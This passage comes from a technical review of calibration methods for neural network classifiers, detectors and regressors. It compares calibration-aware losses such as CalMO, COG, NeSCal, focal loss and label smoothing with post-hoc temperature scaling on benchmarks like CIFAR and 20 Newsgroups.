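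Karandikar's team also proposed interleaved training, which splits the training set in two. According to *ESD* (2023), the network minimizes NLL on one part and the calibration penalty on the other. Its accuracy on the second part is closer to its accuracy on new data, because it has not fitted those labels with NLL. This answers the objection, but it weakens the claim that calibration-aware training needs no separate data. The second part is in effect a calibration set, used to adjust the whole network instead of one temperature. Setting it aside leaves fewer examples for learning to classify.

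*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika et al., 2026) analyses the problem through margins. An example's margin is the logit of its true class minus the highest other logit, so it is negative if the prediction is wrong. Let Q be the average of e^(−margin) over the training set, and K the number of classes. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, its ECE on the training set lies between Q/K and (K − 1)Q. With ten classes and every margin at least 10, the ECE is at most 9 × e^(−10), or about 0.0004. Large margins on the training set therefore guarantee a tiny ECE there, but not on new examples.

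The team observed this with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of weight updates in different directions. In a small network on CIFAR-10, Muon produced unusually large training margins and a training ECE near zero, but the test ECE stayed high. Curvature, which measures how sharply the loss changes as the weights move, was also an unreliable guide to test calibration. Its average correlation with training ECE was between 0.63 and 0.92 for all five optimizers. On test data, the correlation was at least 0.96 for three of them but only 0.15 for AdamW and −0.10 for Muon.

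The team's loss, CalMO, is meant to create margins that carry over to new images. It adds two terms to cross-entropy. The first uses three gradient steps to search for a small change to the image that raises the loss, then penalizes any resulting change in the probabilities. The second penalizes margins that change quickly as the image changes. If a margin stays large for all images close to a training image, similar test images should have reasonable margins too.

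| Optimizer | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, CalMO | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, CalMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 8.1% | 5.6% | 75.2% | 80.1% |
| AdamW | 6.1% | 4.5% | 80.7% | 83.2% |
| Muon | 6.5% | 1.9% | 80.3% | 81.7% |
| SAM | 2.0% | 1.7% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

CalMO lowered the test ECE of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with all four optimizers, and most with Muon, as the theory would suggest. The theory does not guarantee these gains, because for test data it gives only an upper bound on ECE, (K − 1)Q, with each margin taken at the worst point near the image. Q averages a term that is at least 1 for every wrong prediction, so with ten classes and a 20 per cent error rate the bound is at least 1.8, although ECE cannot exceed 1. Morosini and colleagues do not claim that their bounds are tight.

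The experiment was also small. Training lasted 10,000 steps, or about 26 passes through the data, and accuracy stayed well below the 95 per cent that ResNets can reach on CIFAR-10. The experiment compared CalMO with cross-entropy without recalibration. Switching the optimizer to SAM, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, gave cross-entropy an ECE of 2.0 per cent and higher accuracy than CalMO achieved with any other optimizer.

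*Socrates Loss* (2026) adds an "unknown" class to the network's outputs and an uncertainty penalty that changes during training. The paper reports more stable training and a better balance between accuracy and calibration than earlier methods. Training was still unstable with a vision transformer, an image classifier that uses attention instead of convolutions.

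## Putting the calibrator inside training, and other combinations

Ordinary recalibration leaves the trained network fixed. But a large network usually has many settings of its weights with nearly the same training loss, and some may give better probabilities after recalibration than others. Some researchers therefore design the network and its corrector together. The stopping rule of Berta's team partly does this, because it picks the epoch with the lowest loss after temperature scaling, but the corrector does not influence the weight updates.

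### Calibration in One Go

Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, describe joint training as a two-level problem with a leader and a follower. The calibrator is the leader, so its parameters should be the best ones once the network's weights have adapted to them. An exact solution would mean retraining the network for every setting of the calibrator. The method, COG for short, instead updates both at every step, using the same minibatch and the same cross-entropy loss L:

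calibrator ← calibrator − λ₁∇L, network ← network − λ₂∇L, with λ₁ < λ₂.

The calibrator's smaller learning rate λ₁ lets the network adapt faster than the calibrator, as a follower should. The calibrator can be a temperature, a matrix, some extra layers or the network's own last layer. The team recommends using the last layer, so that COG adds no parameters and only makes that layer learn more slowly than the rest.

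The main experiments used ResNet-101 networks trained from scratch, with five random seeds each. The post-hoc methods in the table used the validation set, while the COG calibrators learned from the training set.

| Method | SVHN, NLL | CIFAR-10, NLL | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-100, NLL | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.32 | 0.64 | 90.5% | 2.98 | 65.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.19 | 0.38 | 90.5% | 1.78 | 65.0% |
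| Matrix scaling | 0.16 | 0.28 | 90.7% | 19.10 | 46.4% |
| COG, last layer | 0.16 | 0.38 | 89.9% | 1.08 | 70.5% |
| COG, temperature | 0.16 | 0.40 | 89.5% | 1.30 | 67.6% |
| COG, matrix | 0.16 | 0.41 | 89.3% | 1.93 | 67.7% |

COG's advantage is largest on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, post-hoc matrix scaling did better than every version of COG, with an ECE of 0.7 per cent against 5.3 per cent for the last-layer version. The size of the validation sets explains much of this contrast. Matrix scaling had 10,000 images to fit 110 parameters on CIFAR-10, but only 2,500 images to fit 10,100 parameters on CIFAR-100, where it failed to converge. The comparison did not include penalised matrix scaling, the usual remedy.

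The temperature-scaling results on CIFAR-100 also look too weak, with an ECE of 18.9 per cent after scaling. In *Scaling of Class-wise Training Losses for Post-hoc Calibration*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2023) report that ordinary temperature scaling reduced the ECE of four CIFAR-100 networks from 16 to 21 per cent to 1.0 to 2.5 per cent. Raising the temperature would normally lower the NLL of a network that is still so overconfident, so the fitting probably stopped too early. Kalampalikis and colleagues used the original public code, and Berta's team had found that an earlier version of it sometimes failed to converge.

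The team also trained one network to recognise 40 facial attributes, a task for which post-hoc recalibration needs 40 separate temperatures. The last-layer version had a lower average Brier score than temperature scaling (0.14 against 0.15) but a higher ECE (5.8 against 4.4 per cent with 500 bins), so its advantage was in refinement rather than calibration.

### What a calibrator can learn from training data

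A calibrator can only correct errors that appear in its data, and a temperature fitted to perfectly classified training images would fall towards zero. COG's small learning rate keeps the temperature near its starting value but gives the calibrator no information about mistakes on new images. In these experiments, that information came from the validation set, which the team used to choose the learning rates and the epoch to keep.

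The two-level structure cannot supply it either. Because calibrator and network minimise the same loss L on the same data, the leader's problem is

min over calibrators of (min over networks of L) = min over both of L,

which is the problem that ordinary training already solves. A temperature does not even enlarge the set of possible models, since multiplying the last layer's weights by T cancels a division by T. COG can therefore change only the path that training takes and the point where it stops.

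The learning rates considerably changed that path. On CIFAR-100, the last-layer version started with learning rates of 0.001 for most of the network and 0.00001 for the last layer, and divided both by ten every ten epochs. With that decay, all 300 epochs amount to about 11 epochs at the starting rate. The ordinary networks trained at 0.0001, and the paper mentions the decay only for COG. A short schedule gives the logits less time to grow, and a low learning rate in the last layer limits their growth further. Either could reduce overconfidence without a leader-follower game. Better optimisation would also explain the five-point rise in CIFAR-100 accuracy, which adjusting the temperature could not produce.

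An experiment with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 comes closer to a fair test, because most of the network trained at a learning rate of 0.0001 under both methods. The NLL was 0.81 both for ordinary training and for COG with a temperature or a matrix. Lowering the last layer's learning rate reduced the NLL to 0.76, the same as post-hoc temperature scaling, and raised accuracy from 73.5 to 75.0 per cent. So a slower last layer may help by itself, but a slowly learned temperature did not lower the NLL here.

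The accuracy gain also depended on the architecture. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, the last-layer version was less accurate than ordinary training (67.9 against 69.5 per cent), and label smoothing had a better Brier score (0.38 against 0.44). COG may still be a useful training recipe, but the evidence does not show that it works because of the two-level formulation. A run with one learning rate for all layers and the same decay would help to settle this.

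### Training the last layers twice

An earlier method does the two jobs one after the other. In *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, Jordahn and Olmos (2024) first train the whole network with cross-entropy. They then freeze the feature-extraction layers, replace the final layers with three new ones, and train only the new layers on the same images. The table shows their results for a WideResNet.

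| Dataset | ECE: ordinary | ECE: temperature scaling | ECE: two-stage | NLL: ordinary | NLL: temperature scaling | NLL: two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9% | 4.4% | 2.2% | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.7% | 15.2% | 7.1% | 2.26 | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| SVHN | 3.5% | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. The new layers alone do not explain the gain, because a network with the same layers trained in a single stage had an ECE of 6.7 per cent on CIFAR-10. A variant that adds random noise to the last hidden layer lowered the ECE further, to 1.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 per cent on CIFAR-100, but its NLL was slightly higher than the plain version's.

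Jordahn and Olmos suggest that with frozen features, the classifier can no longer push examples arbitrarily far from the boundaries between classes. Frozen features do not prevent this completely, since larger weights in the new layers would still raise every logit. Early stopping probably matters as much. The validation loss was lowest after an average of only 1.2 epochs of the second stage, when the new layers had been trained on each image about once. Stopping there in effect used the validation set to limit how large the logits could become, much as fitting a temperature does.

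The training loss also fell, which Jordahn and Olmos take as a sign that their method does more than prevent overfitting. But temperature scaling lowered the training loss too, and by more on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. These networks must have been overconfident even on their training images, so the training data here did contain part of the information a calibrator needs.

The method helps less when a network does not overfit. For a small convolutional network with almost equal training and test accuracy, the second stage reduced ECE from 1.0 to 0.8 per cent but also reduced accuracy by 1.7 points. Khodaverdian, Banzuzi and Deckenbach (2025) reproduced most of the original results in *A Reproducibility Study of Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers*, with slight deviations on CIFAR-100, and found that focal loss in the first stage improved calibration further. Kalampalikis's team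 had less success with ResNet-101 on CIFAR-100, where two-stage training lowered accuracy from 65.0 to 52.7 per cent and gave an NLL of 1.99, worse than that of temperature scaling.

### Recalibrating at every training step

The clearest evidence for joint design comes from regression, where a model predicts a probability distribution for a numerical outcome. Calibration here means that, for example, 90 per cent of outcomes fall below the predicted 90 per cent quantile. To check this at all levels, let Z be the predicted probability of a value no higher than the actual outcome. For a calibrated model, Z is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

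Quantile recalibration corrects a trained model by replacing each predicted level with the observed one. If only 80 per cent of outcomes fall below the predicted 90 per cent quantile, that point becomes the 80 per cent quantile. The usual correction is a step function, which gives training no useful gradient. *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (2023) introduced a smooth version.

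Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024), in *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, put this smooth correction inside training. At each step they estimate the density φ of the Z values in the minibatch and minimise the NLL of the recalibrated forecast. For a forecast density f, the loss for one example is

−log f(y | x) − log φ(Z).

Averaged over the minibatch, the second term is the entropy of Z, which is highest when Z is evenly spread. Minimising it therefore makes the uncorrected network less calibrated, whereas an earlier calibration penalty pushes the same entropy up. This is harmless because only the corrected forecast is used, so the network can make errors that the correction can repair. Because the minibatch correction is fitted to the training outcomes, Dheur and Ben Taieb fit a final correction on held-out data.

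They tested the method on 57 tabular datasets, with 15 per cent of each reserved for the final correction. Its NLL was significantly lower than that of an ordinary network recalibrated on the same held-out data, though the two were about equally well calibrated. Both models had a final correction, so the difference must come from training. The NLL was worse when the team applied the correction at each step but blocked gradients from passing through it, which shows that the network has to adapt to the correction.

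The method made no significant difference to a second proper score, which also takes into account how far the forecast lies from the outcome. The gain over ordinary training was largest when the network could predict only a single normal distribution. With a mixture of ten, that gain was no longer significant, although the method still beat ordinary recalibration. Some of the improvement therefore comes from making a rigid forecast more flexible. Each minibatch also took nearly twice as long to process.

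### Calibration losses for fitting the corrector

Researchers have also used calibration-aware losses to fit post-hoc correctors, as Karandikar's team did when it chose temperatures by soft-binned ECE. Jung and colleagues tried label smoothing and focal loss. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, a temperature fitted with cross-entropy left an ECE of 1.0 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent for label smoothing and 3.5 per cent for focal loss. More flexible correctors often did much worse, with ECEs of up to 16 per cent. The bias of these improper losses can offset overfitting during training, but a corrector with few parameters hardly overfits its held-out data, so the bias remains. The two losses did help in some cases, mainly on datasets with very unequal class sizes.

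Jung's own method, class-wise loss scaling, gives more weight to classes on which the model has a high loss. With its initial settings, a class one standard deviation above the average loss gets a weight of 1.35, and a class one standard deviation below gets 0.65. The method then adjusts these settings to make the class losses more equal. It lowered the ECE of temperature scaling for all ten networks trained on balanced data, but only slightly. The largest drop was from 2.5 to 1.8 per cent.

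Weighted cross-entropy is not proper for the original class frequencies. If two classes have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and weights of 0.65 and 1.35, the best forecast for the first class is

0.65 × 0.7 / (0.65 × 0.7 + 1.35 × 0.3) = 0.53.

A single temperature can express little of this bias, but a corrector with separate parameters for each class can express more. The weights may even help if rare classes are more common in the test data than in the training data. On versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes, the method lowered the ECE of a ResNet-110 after temperature scaling from 5.9 to 3.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 8.5 to 4.5 per cent on CIFAR-100. The test sets had 10,000 images, the same as the ordinary balanced ones. If they were balanced, some of the gain came from adjusting to class frequencies that differed from those in training. The study reports only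 ECE and accuracy, so it does not show whether a proper loss improved.

*Optimizing Calibration by Gaining Aware of Prediction Correctness* (2024) disputes the use of cross-entropy more directly. In its example, a network classifying a cat image assigns a probability of 0.41 to the correct class and 0.455 to a wrong one. Halving the temperature raises the correct class to 0.44 and the wrong one to 0.54, while the other classes' combined probability falls. Cross-entropy falls, although the network is now more confident in its mistake. The paper's correctness-aware loss uses only the confidence c and penalises its distance from 1 if the prediction is right and from 0 if it is wrong.

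But one mistake does not show that a confidence of 0.54 is too high. If 54 per cent of predictions with such outputs are right, the sharper forecast is calibrated, and the cat image is one of the other 46 per cent. If the new loss squares the distance, it is the Brier score for the event "the prediction is correct", so it is a proper loss rather than an alternative to one. If it uses the absolute distance, as in part of the paper's analysis, it is improper and rewards exaggerated confidence.

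Refinement, which means giving low confidence to mistakes and high confidence to correct answers, requires more information than the original output contains. The paper's method gets some by also running the classifier on rotated, grey and recoloured copies of each image. A small network then uses all these outputs to choose a temperature for the image. On ordinary ImageNet images, averaged over ten classifiers, the new loss lowered the Brier score from 0.125 to 0.123 without the copies and to 0.119 with them. But the copies raised the ECE from 2.2 to 4.6 per cent, so they improved the separation of right from wrong answers while making calibration worse. With cross-entropy, adding the copies made the Brier score slightly worse.

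## Do the gains survive temperature scaling?

A training loss and a fitted temperature can both lower a network's confidence, so a new loss that beats cross-entropy before temperature scaling may have done no more than the scaling would. A fairer test is to recalibrate every network in the same way, on the same held-out data, and then compare them on proper scoring rules as well as ECE.

The clear and blurred photographs from earlier show why both steps matter. Suppose two networks sort them into two classes, and each gets 98 per cent of the clear ones and 82 per cent of the blurred ones right. The first network's confidence is 0.9996 on clear photographs and 0.954 on blurred ones. The second network's confidence is 0.9 on all of them.

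| Network | ECE before scaling | Log loss before | ECE after scaling | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, separates clear from blurred | 7.7% | 0.374 | 0 | 0.285 |
| Calibrated, does not separate them | 0 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |

Before temperature scaling, the second network has lower ECE and log loss than the first, which is overconfident. After the first is corrected with a temperature of 2, the two no longer differ in ECE, and the first has the lower log loss.

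If a lead in log loss disappears after temperature scaling, it came only from a difference in overall confidence. A lead that remains usually means better separation, but it can also mean that a single temperature corrects one network's confidence errors better than the other's.

### Cross-entropy overtakes the calibrated losses

In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Wang, Feng and Zhang used this test to compare cross-entropy with three ways of restraining confidence: label smoothing, focal loss and an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute logits to the loss. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on the images and a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, five times for each combination. The table shows the ECE in per cent before and after temperature scaling.

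| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.85 → 1.22 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 2.93 → 2.71 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 8.07 → 3.92 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 13.31 → 2.71 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

Networks trained with cross-entropy had the highest ECE on every dataset before temperature scaling and the lowest on all three image datasets afterwards, although their lead over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 was negligible. With histogram binning instead of temperature scaling, they had the lowest ECE on all four datasets. Wang and colleagues call the networks trained with other losses better calibrated but less calibratable.

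The fitted temperatures help explain this. For label smoothing on CIFAR-10, the best temperature was 0.96, so scaling changed the confidences very little. Average confidence already matched accuracy, but the network was overconfident on images where its confidence was low. A single temperature cannot correct overconfidence on some images and underconfidence on others at the same time.

The result also holds on CIFAR-10 when measured by proper losses. Before scaling, cross-entropy had the worst NLL, at 0.468, compared with 0.366 for label smoothing and 0.372 for focal loss. Scaling lowered cross-entropy's NLL to 0.294 and left the other two almost unchanged. After scaling, cross-entropy's Brier score was 0.141, compared with 0.153 for label smoothing and 0.180 for focal loss.

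Some of focal loss's deficit comes from lower accuracy. Its accuracy was 87.8 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 90.5 per cent for cross-entropy, and 59.2 per cent on 20 Newsgroups, against 72.9. Label smoothing's accuracy was within one percentage point of cross-entropy's on every dataset, so accuracy explains little of its deficit.

The team chose the strength of each method that gave the lowest ECE on the test data, which makes the three methods' ECE before scaling look better than it is. That strength may also not be the best one after scaling. On CIFAR-10, a weaker focal loss with γ = 1 reached an ECE of 0.84 per cent after scaling, compared with 0.95 for cross-entropy, a difference well within the variation between runs. The experiment therefore shows that a method strong enough to fix the raw confidence can hurt later recalibration, but not that it does so at every strength.

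On 20 Newsgroups, the L1 penalty gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy after temperature scaling and slightly higher accuracy (73.6 against 72.9 per cent). This was the smallest of the four datasets, so a penalty that limits overfitting could help most there.

### Lost information about difficulty

Wang and colleagues suggest that the restrained networks lose information about which examples are hard. Networks tend to learn easy examples first. If a penalty holds down confidence on the easy examples while the network is still fitting the hard ones, the two groups end up with similar logits.

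To test this, the team recorded when the network learned each training image, meaning the epoch after which it always classified the image correctly. They then plotted each image's highest logit at the end of training. These logits covered a wide range with cross-entropy, but with label smoothing and the L1 penalty they fell in a narrow band where images learned early and late were hard to tell apart.

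The team also tracked the ECE during training, fitting the best possible temperature on the test data after each epoch to rule out fitting errors. With label smoothing, this ECE began to rise around epoch 10 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and after the first learning rate cut on the other two datasets. Stronger smoothing made the rise larger and earlier. The timing is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, because the team did not experimentally vary the difficulty of the examples.

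Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, look for the same loss using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. They report that label smoothing, mixup and many other calibration methods make confidence less useful for telling correct predictions from wrong ones. In one example, label smoothing lowered the ECE from 4.80 to 3.93 but also lowered the AUROC from 90 to 78 per cent.

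Their theoretical argument is only partly convincing. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so a method can lower the ECE just by lowering confidence everywhere. Singh and colleagues replace the accuracy in this difference with a formula that rises with the AUROC, and conclude that better separation lowers the ECE too. But that formula measures how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones at an average threshold. For a classifier that is right half the time and whose confidence separates the two perfectly, the formula gives 0.75, although the accuracy is 0.5.

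AUROC can also mislead when networks differ in accuracy, since a network that no longer makes obvious mistakes is left with subtler ones. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* reports an AUROC of 0.877 for cross-entropy and 0.874 for label smoothing. But when the least confident predictions were discarded first, the error rate among those kept, averaged over all cut-off points, was 6.1 per cent with cross-entropy and 5.3 per cent with label smoothing, so the network with the lower AUROC would have served a user better.

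In *Calibration Bottleneck* (2024), Wang and Zhang found that weight decay makes networks harder to recalibrate. When they examined the features of each hidden layer, calibratability was best in the middle layers and worse towards the top. They attribute this to over-compression, in which the last layers discard differences between examples that post-hoc recalibration could have used. They propose avoiding over-training the top layers. This resembles the slowly trained last layer and the two-stage training of the previous section, and may help explain why those methods sometimes improved the NLL.

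### Inverse focal loss

If restraining confidence makes a network less calibratable, encouraging it might do the reverse. Wang and colleagues tested this with an inverse focal loss,

−(1 + p)^γ ln p,

where p is again the probability of the true class. With γ = 2, it multiplies cross-entropy's gradient at the last layer by 0.67 when p is 0.2, by 1.21 when p is 0.5 and by 3.25 when p is 0.9. The network therefore keeps learning from examples that it already classifies confidently, which focal loss almost ignores.

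Like focal loss, it is not proper, but it errs in the opposite direction, toward overconfidence. With γ = 2, two classes and a true probability of 0.8, the expected loss is lowest at a forecast of about 0.95. A temperature of about 2 would correct the forecast in this case.

As expected, inverse focal loss generally made raw calibration worse, but after temperature scaling it had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Cross-entropy was still better on SVHN, and ordinary focal loss with γ = 1 did best on 20 Newsgroups. With histogram binning, inverse focal loss beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 but not on SVHN or CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was similar to cross-entropy's on the image datasets and lower on 20 Newsgroups when γ was large.

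These results show that a model's overconfidence before scaling is a poor predictor of its calibration afterward. They are weaker evidence in favor of the loss itself, because the ranking depends on the dataset and the recalibration method. The comparison also relies on ECE, and the differences in ECE after scaling are small.

### Smoothing predictions between neighbours

*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* proposes a penalty, NeSCal, intended to reduce errors that temperature scaling cannot correct. It encourages the network to give similar probabilities to training examples with similar representations.

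Training begins with ordinary cross-entropy. At a chosen epoch, the method takes the features from the last hidden layer, links each training example to its ten nearest neighbours, and keeps these links fixed from then on. The loss becomes

cross-entropy + λ × average JS(p, q) over all linked pairs,

where p and q are the probability vectors of two neighbours. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of p and q from their midpoint. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for identical vectors and 1 for complete disagreement. For the vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3), it is 0.047. The weight λ then falls gradually to zero by the end of training.

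Suppose the network predicts the same class for two neighbours, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, and each prediction is correct with probability 0.8. Averaging the confidences corrects both. If both confidences were 0.95, averaging would change nothing, and only a global correction such as temperature scaling would help. If the confidences were 0.9 and 0.7 and matched the true probabilities, averaging would make both wrong.

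The paper turns this into an exact condition. Let a₁ and a₂ be the true probabilities that the two predictions are correct, and let e₁ and e₂ be the errors in their confidences. Averaging lowers the expected total of the squared errors if and only if

(a₁ − a₂)² < E[(e₁ − e₂)²],

where the expectation is over repeated training runs. Smoothing therefore removes only the part of the error that differs between neighbours, and a temperature mainly removes the part they share. In principle, the two should add to each other.

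Simulations with known probabilities support this. When the network was overconfident in one region and underconfident in another, NeSCal had smaller errors than a network corrected with the best temperature for the test data. When both regions were wrong in the same direction, temperature scaling did best, and NeSCal did worse than plain cross-entropy.

### Eight losses under the same test

The main experiments compare NeSCal with cross-entropy and six other losses in eleven settings, five with images, three with tabular data and three with text. The team chose each method's hyperparameters by validation NLL, usually trained four networks per method, and fitted the temperatures on the same validation data. The table shows test NLL before and after scaling for six settings. Covertype is a tabular dataset with seven classes.

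| Training loss | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Covertype | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.207 → 0.186 | 0.878 → 0.849 | 0.879 → 0.807 | 1.470 → 1.442 | 0.252 → 0.248 | 0.813 → 0.731 |
| Focal loss | 0.182 → 0.181 | 0.846 → 0.845 | 0.768 → 0.768 | 1.496 → 1.495 | 0.365 → 0.293 | 0.785 → 0.707 |
| Label smoothing | 0.229 → 0.219 | 0.897 → 0.895 | 0.839 → 0.837 | 1.482 → 1.456 | 0.277 → 0.259 | 0.641 → 0.636 |
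| Margin-based smoothing | 0.223 → 0.221 | 0.861 → 0.856 | 0.821 → 0.817 | 1.429 → 1.421 | 0.249 → 0.249 | 0.631 → 0.632 |
| MMCE | 0.203 → 0.203 | 0.894 → 0.863 | 0.884 → 0.831 | 1.480 → 1.461 | 0.251 → 0.246 | 0.765 → 0.697 |
| MDCA | 0.209 → 0.186 | 0.889 → 0.858 | 0.879 → 0.814 | 1.441 → 1.410 | 0.253 → 0.249 | 0.780 → 0.734 |
| Soft AvUC | 0.207 → 0.186 | 0.876 → 0.848 | 0.869 → 0.821 | 1.440 → 1.407 | 0.251 → 0.245 | 0.779 → 0.721 |
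| NeSCal | 0.184 → 0.170 | 0.803 → 0.794 | 0.776 → 0.761 | 1.413 → 1.410 | 0.250 → 0.245 | 0.802 → 0.729 |

Temperature scaling changed the rankings by ECE more than the rankings by NLL. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, label smoothing had the lowest ECE of the eight losses before scaling (1.4 per cent) and the highest afterwards (2.5 per cent). Cross-entropy's ECE fell from 5.9 to 1.6 per cent, the lowest of the eight after scaling.

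After temperature scaling, label smoothing had a worse NLL than cross-entropy in all four combinations of the two CIFAR datasets and two networks. This may be partly because temperature scaling only approximates the subtraction and rescaling that undo label smoothing. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, label smoothing had an NLL of 0.183 after temperature scaling, but 0.164 with a more flexible method that also uses the network's features, which had apparently kept some information that the outputs had lost. Cross-entropy reached 0.158 with temperature scaling alone. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, none of five recalibration methods brought label smoothing below 0.211, so the choice of method does not fully explain the deficit there.

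Label smoothing also compares less favourably on log loss than on other measures. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing was more accurate than the one trained with cross-entropy (94.6 against 93.7 per cent) and had a better Brier score before scaling (0.087 against 0.095). Someone who cares mainly about the Brier score might reasonably prefer label smoothing.

On 20 Newsgroups, label smoothing had a much lower NLL than cross-entropy before and after temperature scaling, although cross-entropy had the lower ECE after scaling (2.1 against 2.7 per cent). Label smoothing also raised accuracy from 76.9 to 83.2 per cent, which temperature scaling cannot do. With fewer than 14,000 training documents, label smoothing seems to have helped mainly by reducing overfitting. It did not improve accuracy on the same dataset in the 2021 experiments, which used a different network.

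After temperature scaling, focal loss still had a lower NLL than cross-entropy in all four CIFAR combinations, but in three of them the gap was smaller than the standard deviation across cross-entropy runs. The advantage was clear only for the WideResNet on CIFAR-100 (0.768 against 0.807).

On tabular data, focal loss did worse than cross-entropy even after temperature scaling. Its raw ECE was about 14 per cent on both Covertype and the four-class dataset Jannis, while cross-entropy's was below 2 per cent. Scaling helped, but focal loss's NLL remained well above cross-entropy's (0.293 against 0.248 on Covertype and 0.758 against 0.712 on Jannis). Cross-entropy was already well calibrated on these datasets, so there was no overconfidence for focal loss to offset.

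NeSCal had a lower NLL than cross-entropy in all eleven settings, both before and after temperature scaling. After scaling, it had the lowest NLL of all eight losses in seven of the eight image and tabular settings; soft AvUC was slightly better on Tiny-ImageNet. NeSCal also did best in six of those eight settings when each loss was paired with the best of five correctors for it.

The gain that remained after temperature scaling varied a good deal. For the ResNet-50, the NLL after scaling was 9 per cent lower than cross-entropy's on CIFAR-10 and 6 per cent lower on CIFAR-100. On the three tabular datasets, the difference was between 0.5 and 1.2 per cent. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, scaling reduced the lead from 0.022 to 0.001.

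A control experiment supports the idea behind the method by showing that the gains on CIFAR depend on which examples the penalty links. When the team linked random examples instead of neighbours, at a matched penalty strength, the NLL before scaling was almost the same as with cross-entropy.

The comparison may favour NeSCal in two ways. On CIFAR-100, the team tried 35 combinations of starting epoch and weight for NeSCal but only two strengths of label smoothing, and cross-entropy had no extra setting to tune. The team also picked each network's epoch by its validation NLL before scaling. Berta's team had found that picking by the NLL after scaling lowers cross-entropy's log loss on CIFAR-100 by about 3 per cent. Selecting that way could narrow NeSCal's 6 per cent lead there, though NeSCal might also benefit. The differences of about 1 per cent on tabular data are small enough for such choices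 to matter.

### Object detection and regression

In object detection, whether the gains survive depends heavily on which post-hoc method is the baseline. A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a labelled object closely enough. A detection version of the ECE compares confidence with the share of correct boxes.

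Cal-DETR, a 2023 training method for transformer-based detectors, estimates the model's uncertainty and uses it to adjust the class logits. It also mixes logits during training as regularisation. Cal-DETR reported better calibration than competing training methods, with detection performance at least as good.

Kuzucu and colleagues disputed such claims in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (2024). They argued that the usual ways of evaluating detectors and applying temperature scaling to them lead to wrong conclusions. They adapted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to detection and measured accuracy and calibration together. On COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes, an ordinary detector corrected with isotonic regression had a detection ECE more than seven percentage points lower than Cal-DETR's.

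This is strong evidence against the claim that calibrated detectors need calibration-aware training. A single temperature was probably too weak a baseline, because it cannot shift all probabilities up or down as Platt scaling can. But a lower calibration error does not show whether Cal-DETR is better at separating correct boxes from wrong ones. Testing that would require applying the same isotonic correction to Cal-DETR and comparing the detectors on a proper loss.

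The results are more even in regression. In a large 2023 study comparing calibration penalties with post-hoc methods, Dheur and Ben Taieb found that post-hoc methods gave the best calibration. They attribute this to the guarantees that held-out data provides. Penalties offered a good compromise between calibration and sharpness, meaning narrow predicted distributions. Dheur and Ben Taieb later tried to get both with a method that includes recalibration in training.

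### Better confidence or better prediction

Comparing each loss's lead over cross-entropy before and after scaling roughly shows how much of its gain came from a global change of confidence. For focal loss with the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, the lead in NLL was 0.110 before scaling and 0.039 after, so about a third survived. In the other three CIFAR combinations, a fifth or less survived. For NeSCal, between 45 and 75 per cent of the lead survived in three of the four combinations, and almost none in the fourth.

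With the WideResNet, label smoothing and its margin-based version were better calibrated than cross-entropy on both CIFAR datasets before temperature scaling, but worse calibrated afterwards. Their whole advantage there came from a change in confidence. On 20 Newsgroups, label smoothing kept more than half of its advantage after scaling, which is consistent with its higher accuracy.

The penalties that estimate calibration error directly have the weakest record under this test. After scaling, MMCE had a worse NLL than cross-entropy in all four CIFAR combinations, while MDCA and soft AvUC were about equal to cross-entropy or worse. On Tiny-ImageNet, MDCA and soft AvUC beat cross-entropy by about 2 per cent, only slightly more than the variation between runs. The comparison paired MDCA only with cross-entropy, although its developers also tested it with focal loss, so better pairings are not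 ruled out. Karandikar's combination of focal loss and soft AvUC beat recalibrated cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, but by ECE alone.

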